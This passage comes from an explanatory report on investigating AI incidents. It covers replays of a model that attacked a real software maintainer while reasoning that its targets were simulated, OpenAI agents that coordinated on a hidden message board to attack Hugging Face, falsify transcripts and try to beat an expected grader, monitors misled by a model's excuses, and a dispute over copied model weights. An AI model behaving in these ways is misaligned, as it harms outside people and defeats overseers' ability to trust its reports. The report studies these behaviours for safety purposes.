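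Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the test, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a general weakness at reasoning does not explain this well. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found also favoured the conclusion that made the attack acceptable, namely that the maintainer was simulated.

In the replays too, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as an attack went on. The researchers had Opus 5 judge whether the results of the agent's commands justified this shift. In 18 of 25 runs, it judged that the results were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they were evidence neither for nor against a link in six runs, and evidence for one in the remaining run.

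These findings fit motivated reasoning, but the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. In most capture-the-flag exercises, everything the player meets is simulated. A model that strongly expected this would read ambiguous details as confirmation even if doing so gave it no advantage. And because the maintainer was real, sound arguments for saying so were easy to find, which left less need for bad ones. A better test would keep the evidence about the maintainer the same but change the task so that answering "simulated" no longer helped the model finish it. If the bad arguments persisted, expectation would explain them better than motive.

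In an experiment reported in its September assessment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the PyPI run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions, described it as simulated after 72%, and ignored the question after the rest.

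So the model was able to recognise the evidence, and something in its context prevented it from doing so. The context included many hours of work on a plan that only made sense in a simulation. It also included the operators' false statement that the model had no internet access, which was a fair reason to expect a simulation. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

Another possibility is that the model simply didn't consider the harm. Depending on the model, the chain of thought mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which the attack continued. The rest contain no visible reasoning about harm that could be called biased. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that alignment training, which is meant to make the model act as its developers intend, may have carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. That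 alone could produce correct answers alongside harmful actions.

#### Looking for the cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached convenient conclusions, because such models finish more tasks. They call their evidence indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic did have that information when it assessed the earlier incidents. It looked at transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and found examples of biased reasoning. If the rewards directly encouraged such reasoning, it would be expected to become more frequent as training went on, but it did not. The company found no single root cause. These findings count against the simplest version of AISI's hypothesis, though the habit might have come from another stage of training.

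The two organisations' agreement about motivated reasoning is also less independent than it may appear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already used the phrase for both the PyPI and the AISI incidents on 31 August. The two teams then shared and discussed their findings before publishing on the same day in October. AISI has since been giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review.

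### How far to trust the written reasoning

Much of this argument depends on the chain of thought. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

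A model can use a hint like that without writing anything down, but it may need to work through a complicated plan in text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models struggled to hide their intentions when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. An attack lasting many hours is such a task, so the transcript is probably a good guide to how Mythos 5 carried it out. It is a weaker guide to why the model treated the target as acceptable, because that judgement takes only a sentence, and the sentence may play no part in the decision.

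In July, Anthropic announced, based on Claude's chain of thought, that Claude had apparently attacked real targets in the earlier incidents because it believed they were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Chain-of-thought evidence may be even less reliable for newer models. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

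#### Resampling a step in the reasoning

Investigators can test whether a written reason matters by removing it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, cut a chain of thought just before a given sentence and have the model continue from there many times. Some of the continuations begin with a sentence that means much the same as the original, and others go a different way. The effect of the sentence is roughly

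P(outcome | original sentence) − P(outcome | a sentence with a different meaning).

If Mythos 5 attacks just as often in the runs where it does not write that the maintainer is "presumably staged", the remark was not causing the attack. But the model may express the same idea a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues resample to replace the idea each time it returns, and record how persistent it is.

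They applied this to scenarios in which a model finds a chance to blackmail someone who plans to shut it down. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, although a reader of the transcript might well have taken them for the motive. Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model had produced itself.

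That second result matters for AISI's replays because the researchers wrote the edits. They matched the model's own note-taking style when adding the edits to the summary, which may have reduced the problem, but Mythos 5 might still have responded more strongly to the same facts if it had discovered and recorded them itself. In that case, the 25 out of 25 result would make the facts seem less important than they were.

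#### Anthropic's edits and its look inside the model

Anthropic also replayed edited transcripts of the PyPI incident, making changes at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the malicious software. With evidence that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. The evidence changed what the model wrote far more than what it did, as in AISI's replays.

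Telling the model plainly that the target was live on the public internet had a much larger effect than strong hints had. The model then never uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The prohibition in AISI's summary had a similar effect.

Anthropic also tested how long a warning keeps affecting the model. It inserted a user message reminding the model which systems were in scope and varied how much the model did between the reminder and the next harmful step.

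| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity weakens an instruction it would otherwise obey. If that is right, part of what looks like biased reasoning is a tendency to continue whatever the context already contains. Every replay from the middle of an attack, including AISI's, would also be measuring a model that already has momentum. XenoSpectrum similarly reports that in the October assessments, recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but attacks that had begun almost never stopped.

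Anthropic could also examine the model's activations for signs that its internal state differed from its words. One tool turns activations into a paragraph of plain English, and another measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. For the PyPI run, the results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated.

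This is weak evidence, because the first tool can produce false details and the second gives scores only for single words. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but these are the two methods that depend on the model's stated reasons being accurate. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on unsummarised chains of thought for AISI's replays, and they say it is unclear how anyone could verify their contents.

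Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the main AISI transcript and the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of those eight. Anthropic judged that the main attack was about as serious as the PyPI incident but departed somewhat less from the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

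### Better training or recognition of the test

A single incident can't show whether such behaviour is common. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore had an AI system generate 100 scenarios, each a simulated security challenge with a stated target. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as in the incident. The researchers recorded how far each model went towards attacking someone outside the challenge, with an attempt to deliver malicious code as the last stage.

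| Model | Runs | Reached the last stage | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
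| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 500 runs of Mythos 5 were five repetitions of each of 100 scenarios, and repetitions of one scenario probably turn out alike. The usual correction is

effective number of runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of repetitions and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, the 500 runs count in full and the interval around 60% is about 56% to 64%. If ρ is 1, only the 100 scenarios count and the interval is about 50% to 69%. Either way, the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is too large to put down to chance.

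The 60% should not replace the 21% from the original tests as an estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the researchers built these scenarios to resemble the incident, with an agent already stuck. Among the models with a rate of zero, Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm as its reason for holding back, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might behave worse. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the context window before reaching the turn limit.

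The newer Anthropic models attack far less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models held back because they recognised a test. Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view. In its September assessment, adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training.

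The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in both their training and their tendency to recognise a test, so awareness of testing is a confounder. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. But this measure includes only suspicions that a model writes down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted the idea.

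A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises the test. Then

overall attack rate = share of runs in which it does not recognise the test × attack rate in those runs.

Opus 5's overall attack rate is 1%. Awareness could account for the whole improvement only if Opus 5 attacked as often as Mythos 5 (60%) whenever it failed to recognise the test. In that case, it must have recognised the test in more than 98% of runs. If it recognised the test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be 10%, a large improvement on Mythos 5 but still ten times the rate in the table.

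Suspecting that the surroundings are simulated can have the opposite effect, because a model may act more freely if it treats its targets as imaginary. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The researchers therefore left the model out of the main replay results.

Models also make such statements when nobody is testing them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed this kind of awareness in 0.76% of internal work. They advise evaluators to treat harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence even when the model correctly wrote that it was in one, because Mythos 5 wrote the same about a real person.

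The measured rates of harm also depend heavily on the choice of simulation. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs. In AISI's scenarios, those two newer models reached the last stage in 1% of runs or fewer. Anthropic's scenario had no solution within its stated scope, and the two teams counted different actions as harmful. Mythos 5 did worst of the three models in both sets of tests, but the rates for the two newer models differed by a factor of 30 or more.

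## Reading a thousand transcripts with AI: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been searching for clues about how the test would score them. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

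AISI could investigate Mythos 5 by running it again, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the model behind most of the attack. Their evidence was text, far more than they could read, so they used another AI model to read it and worked largely from the counts it produced.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits between late July and mid-August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board containing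 over 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. Formally these were 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI asked for. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation's scope included neither of these, nor how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had also erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the software the agents were misusing. The investigators could therefore trace how this attack grew, but not how the agents came to use such boards.

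About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The investigators had access to Sol, but replaying its runs would have tested the model behind only that 5%.

#### Choosing the transcripts

OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but it doesn't reliably show how common they were. Most agents in a sample chosen this way will have had something to do with the target, whatever the agents outside the sample were doing.

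The investigators tested how complete the set was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the set for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It chose them with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board in the relevant week.

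On the combined set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. They linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not link the remaining one to any agent in the set. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. With 99 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from just under 95% to nearly 100%, so the sample supports a slightly weaker claim. The sample does rule out a gap nearly as large as the one in the first set.

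The check is of messages rather than agents, so an agent that posted hundreds of times counts for more than one that posted twice. It also covers only the main board. The investigators think the agents' other channels carried a small minority of the communication.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run, which might last days, whereas the log of Uber's car in Tempe gave the time of each prediction to a tenth of a second. The investigators needed the order of events to work out which agents had influenced which others. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

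To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. But the tests mostly covered stretches with many known times, and the worst error was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show hundreds of agents joining an attack over a morning, but using them to decide which of two agents had an idea first would be risky.

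### How text became counts

The investigators ran twelve sweeps of all the transcripts, each looking for one type of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn a human. In each sweep, an AI classifier (GPT-5.6 Sol) read every transcript in sections, listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a summary. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

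They could not check much, because many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, reading all 1,300 would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The resulting numbers depend heavily on what the classifier was looking for:

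| What the investigators measured | One way of counting | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Agents interested in altering their own records | At least 20% | About 50% |
| Share of the board devoted to the attack at its height | About 60% of messages and files | About 90% of the messages rated most important |
| Share of the board made up of files | 87% of entries | About 8%, counting each file once |

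The explanation for the last row is that agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and each piece was a separate entry. The first row is harder to resolve. The lower figure comes from a sweep that used a narrow definition of "interest", while the higher one comes from earlier estimates that used a looser standard and included some other ways of interfering with the scoring. If 20% were an ordinary survey result from 1,300 people, its confidence interval would be about 18% to 22%. That interval would account for sampling error but not for the 30-point difference that depends on the definition.

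Some findings rest on much smaller samples. One agent acted as a coordinator and assigned work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. Investigators traced 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator. That is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to almost 600 of the 1,200 agents. An agent that received an assignment may not have carried it out, and one that did might have done the same thing without it.

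The investigators also report that they saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. This matters for judging the agents' intentions, but it comes from classifiers run over 10 to 30 transcripts. If a share p of all agents had drawn that conclusion, the chance of seeing none of them in a random sample of n would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If about 10% of the agents had thought the attack was allowed, a random sample of 30 transcripts would have a 5% chance of including none of them. With 10 transcripts, the chance would be 5% if the share were about 26%. The finding is therefore compatible with the possibility that a sizeable minority of agents, perhaps more than a hundred, thought the attack was allowed.

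#### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts, which undermines any count based on them. A sweep and follow-up work found clear signs of falsification in 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%. The investigators know the sweep missed some cases because they came across several themselves.

An analyst who knows the classifier's sensitivity (how often it flags true cases) and specificity (how often it passes the rest) can correct for its mistakes. The flagged transcripts are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

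observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the sweep caught 70% of the true cases and correctly passed 99% of the others. The true rate would then be (0.074 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1), or about 9.3%, which is roughly 120 transcripts. Both error rates are assumptions, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

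| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 7.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 9.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 13.0% |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 10.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.7% |

The investigators regard the evidence in the 96 transcripts as clear, so false alarms are probably few and the last row is unlikely. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because someone would have to read a random sample of transcripts in full and count how many true cases the classifier had flagged. Reading a hundred transcripts would take thousands of hours, and with a true rate near 7%, only about seven would be true cases. If the classifier had flagged five of the seven, its estimated sensitivity would be 71%, with an interval from 36% to 92%. With specificity kept at 0.99, the corrected rate could then lie anywhere from 7% to 18%.

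When a behaviour is very rare, false alarms can outnumber true cases. The sweep for agents that thought of alerting a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. With a specificity of 99%, a sweep of 1,300 transcripts would produce 13 false alarms even if no agent had considered it. Entering ten hits in the formula with that specificity gives a true rate below zero, so this sweep's specificity must have been above 99%. Even so, up to seven of its ten hits were mistakes. A human can check ten hits by hand, but that does not reveal how many cases the sweep missed.

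Anthropic relied on similar classifiers for its September assessment of Claude's attacks, and advises more caution about a rate from a single classifier than about a comparison between conditions. The formula shows why. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, then

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the values assumed above, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as about 14 in the classifier's results, which is too small but in the right direction.

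This no longer holds if the error rates differ between conditions, which can happen because a model's reasoning can influence the classifier that reads it. Anthropic tested new chain-of-thought monitors on its own incidents. The monitors would have missed Mythos 5's upload of malicious software, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation convinced them too. A classifier with this weakness would miss more misconduct by models that give more convincing excuses.

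### Why nine in ten agents joined

The most striking count concerns 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them joined in. It would be natural to conclude that the board drew them into it, but the figure doesn't show how much difference the board made. For that, one would need to compare

P(attack | agent has the board) − P(attack | same agent without the board).

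The first term is about 0.9. The second could be anything from 0 to 1, because the investigators' analysis covers only agents that used the board. On these counts alone, the board's effect could be anywhere from raising the attack rate by about 90 percentage points to lowering it by about 10.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The ones that found the board were not typical, because OpenAI had usually given them an impossible task by mistake. They could not succeed honestly, so they looked for a way to cheat and found the board. An impossible task could therefore lead an agent both to the board and to the attack, which makes it a confounder, like the medication questions in the chatbot example. The four-hour condition also favours agents that OpenAI let run for a long time, and these had more opportunity to join any project, on or off the board.

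The 533 agents also influenced one another, and they all read the same message board in the same week. They are therefore closer to one observation of how agents behave when they can communicate than to 533 independent ones.

Other evidence makes it likely that the board mattered. The investigators could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow a discovery as it spread. Participation climbed from about 20% to over 90% in the hours after one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it. Few agents would have found that method on their own. Like the explanation of the Tempe crash, this argument relies on recorded steps rather than a comparison of rates.

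But the rise in participation doesn't show whether agents joined because the board gave them a working method or because it showed them that hundreds of others were already taking part. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave two reasons, but as the Mythos 5 tests showed, a written reason may have had no effect on the decision. To separate the effect of the method from that of the other agents, a researcher could replay the agent's run with the method in its notes and no mention of other agents, then with the other agents present and no method. Both replays require the model, which OpenAI had locked away.

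The investigators also had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The labeling agents found an interest in how the scoring worked in 97 of them, a direct assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. An agent could get more than one label, and the investigators had no time to check the labels. The labels suggest that most of these agents were not simply following orders. Agents that joined earlier or later may have had different motives.

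### The part played by the test itself

At OpenAI's request, the investigators also considered whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Each task in the test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and instructions to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. Its developers say that roughly 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

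Wijk and colleagues answer that the test did contribute. Impossible tasks pushed agents to look widely for ways to cheat. The nature of the tasks led them to search for other versions of the software, which brought them to the system where the board was. They had also read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and within hours the agents had worked out answers that OpenAI would have accepted. Much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to get past the grader they expected.

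This is a persuasive account of how the incident unfolded, but like the account of the board it has no comparison group. OpenAI's launch records could supply one. Suppose that 35% of all the agents it launched had impossible tasks, while 80% of those on the board did. The odds of ending up on the board would then be

(0.80 / 0.20) / (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 7.4

times as high for an agent with an impossible task as for one with a solvable task. This calculation needs only a list of which agent had which task, not the transcripts of the agents that stayed away. It would also be less open to confounding than most comparisons of this kind, because the agents did not choose their tasks. Wijk and colleagues write that agents on the board "usually" had impossible tasks but do not give the share.

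Even a large ratio would not rule out other causes. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took up requests from strangers so readily. Testing that explanation was outside the scope of the investigation.

Readers discussed ExploitGym's role in the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the findings posted on the forum LessWrong. One called the test a significant cause in its own right and wanted it withdrawn. The reader argued that every impossible task produces an agent with instructions to hack and no honest way to succeed. The same reader had also accused the agents of making up the grader. Another pointed out that the test's public code does penalise answers reached by an unintended route, so the agents had made a reasonable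 but false inference.

### An analyst from the same family

GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described an agent's plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

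Sol also made ordinary mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. On another occasion, an AI agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

A second review by the same model does little to solve this. If two reviewers each miss 30% of deceptive acts and their errors are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%, but if they miss the same acts, they will still miss 30%. A model from another developer might have missed different acts. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether OpenAI had allowed the investigators to use one, but the answer is unclear from the investigators' account.

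With Sol's help, three people reconstructed in six days a sequence of events that they could not otherwise have covered in that time. Their central findings, that the agents used a shared board and attacked Hugging Face from it, also rest on messages and passages that the three had read themselves. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from the investigation that the idea of people using AI to defend themselves against rogue AI "came up short". The evidence is weaker for the investigation's rates and for its claims that something did not happen. For example, an AI agent reported only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to hide from people, but a sympathetic reader would probably reach that conclusion whether or not it was true.

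#### Who controlled the evidence

Other objections on LessWrong concerned OpenAI's control over the work. Commenters complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that the investigators could not use the main model or run experiments that removed one factor at a time. One wrote that nobody should call the result independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and decline to invite the investigators next time. Another noted in OpenAI's defence that the company had twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in their data.

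The investigators disclose that OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public and limited them to 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, so they paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their substantive claims.

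One critic called for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. Official status would not have removed the dependence on a company for data, since the NTSB also relied on Uber for much of its data about the Tempe crash. But the NTSB did not need Uber's invitation to investigate.

### Searching for incidents nobody has reported

The Hugging Face investigators knew that an attack had taken place, but a developer checking whether its own models have done anything similar has to search records that may contain no such incident. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents.

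In August, Anthropic staff gathering material for METR came across a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to carry out the original search quickly, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts, including this one, from tests that also had internet access. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because it would never have received those transcripts. OpenAI's first selection for the Hugging Face investigators had the same type of gap.

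Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident would be harder to find. The search finds an incident only if both stages flag it. If the first scan catches 95% of incidents and Claude recognises 80% of those, the full search catches 76%.

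Making the second stage more sensitive also produces more false alarms. If Claude wrongly flagged just one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to read about 9,200 false alarms to find four real incidents. With a stricter threshold, Claude would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real incidents.

A useful rate of Claude attacking outsiders would count only the runs in which it had a hacking task and a working internet connection. Dividing four by 481 million does not give that rate, because in most of those transcripts Claude had no reason to attack anyone and no means of doing so. Anthropic's first search failed because the company did not know which runs had both the task and the connection.

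## Whether one model was copied from another: the Pangu and Qwen dispute

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew which models had written their transcripts, but in other cases a model's identity is in dispute. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights, for anyone to download. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which claimed that Huawei had built the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model made by its competitor Alibaba.

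Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied this the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had trained the model independently and had not built it by further training another company's model. The paper soon disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survives. The paper lists six names, but the press treated the group as anonymous. TMTPOST's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

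The two models differ in size and design. Qwen 2.5 14B is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every word. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, meaning many of its layers hold several alternative sub-networks and the model uses only some of them at a time. A developer can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of it several times and training the result further. This is called upcycling, and HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing it in secret.

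### A fingerprint made of standard deviations

HonestAGI's measure compares the attention weights of two language models layer by layer. The attention mechanism in each layer, which lets the model draw on earlier words, uses four large matrices of weights: query, key, value and output. Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the entries in each matrix, so a model with 48 layers gives 48 numbers for the query matrices, 48 for the key matrices and so on. They rescaled each series to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its shape across the layers mattered, and then computed the correlation between the two models' series.

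For Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. Their average, 0.927, is the figure that circulated widely.

Yoon and colleagues also tried the measure on models whose ancestry is public. The curves of a Llama model hardly changed after Nvidia fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose). The most relevant check was on an earlier Alibaba model that the company had openly upcycled from a dense one, and the curves stayed similar there too. So a derived model tends to keep its parent's curves. But the accusation depends on how often two unrelated models have similar curves, which these checks did not measure.

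Some of the other evidence concerned code. TMTPOST reports that Huawei's files contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". In *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Zhang (2025) quotes Huawei as saying that some basic components drew on open-source code from other models and that it had marked the copyright as the licences require. This is a reasonable explanation of the notices, because a company can borrow the code that runs a model and still train its own weights.

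### What to compare 0.927 with

According to TMTPOST, critics on Chinese developer forums objected that standard deviations are not enough to settle whether two models are similar. The measure does discard a lot of information, since it reduces a matrix with millions of entries to one number. But a crude measure can still be good evidence if unrelated models almost never score as high. To find out whether that is so, an investigator needs the null distribution, which is the spread of scores the measure gives under the null hypothesis (here, that the developers trained the two models independently).

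The usual p-value for a correlation does not supply it. Yoon and colleagues mention computing such p-values, but these test whether the true correlation is zero, and unrelated models can have correlated curves for ordinary reasons. Weights may, for example, spread out gradually from the early layers to the late ones in many models. With 48 layers, a correlation of 0.5 gives

t = 0.5 × √(46 / (1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 3.9,

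and a p-value of about 0.0003. By that standard a great many independent models would be "significantly" related.

HonestAGI made a rough comparison across twelve models. Most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) treats 0.3 to 0.7 as the background range for unrelated pairs. But several of the twelve models were related, and the range covers only "most" pairs, leaving out the highest scores, which matter most here. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so even if the other 65 were unrelated and Pangu and Qwen had the highest correlation, the p-value could be no lower than 1/66, or about 0.015. Pairs that share a model are also not independent observations.

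HonestAGI later conceded part of this point. In *LLM-Fingerprint*, sweetsky123's unofficial re-upload of the group's page, HonestAGI wrote that some other models may also overlap in their value and output matrices, the two for which Pangu and Qwen had the highest correlations. But it answered that the resemblance extended to almost every component it examined, including the bias terms (constants that a layer adds) on the query, key and value matrices, which Qwen had kept after most open models dropped them. That is more evidence, but a model's components all come from the same training run, so the similarities between them can't be counted as independent coincidences.

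Later work has been kinder to the measure than the critics were. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, assembled a benchmark of 149 models, built from well-known base models by 13 kinds of modification. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that on this benchmark HonestAGI's measure found 99.2% of the derived models at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. A match at that threshold multiplies the odds of derivation by about 99. If an investigator thought beforehand that one new model in a hundred was a secret copy of Qwen, the odds after a match would be

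(1 / 99) × 99 = 1,

or an even chance. Starting from one in ten, the probability would be about 92%. A score far above the threshold would count for more. These figures also assume that the benchmark's unrelated models resemble each other as much as Pangu and Qwen would if Huawei's account were true, and nobody can check that from the benchmark alone.

### Shuffling the hidden units

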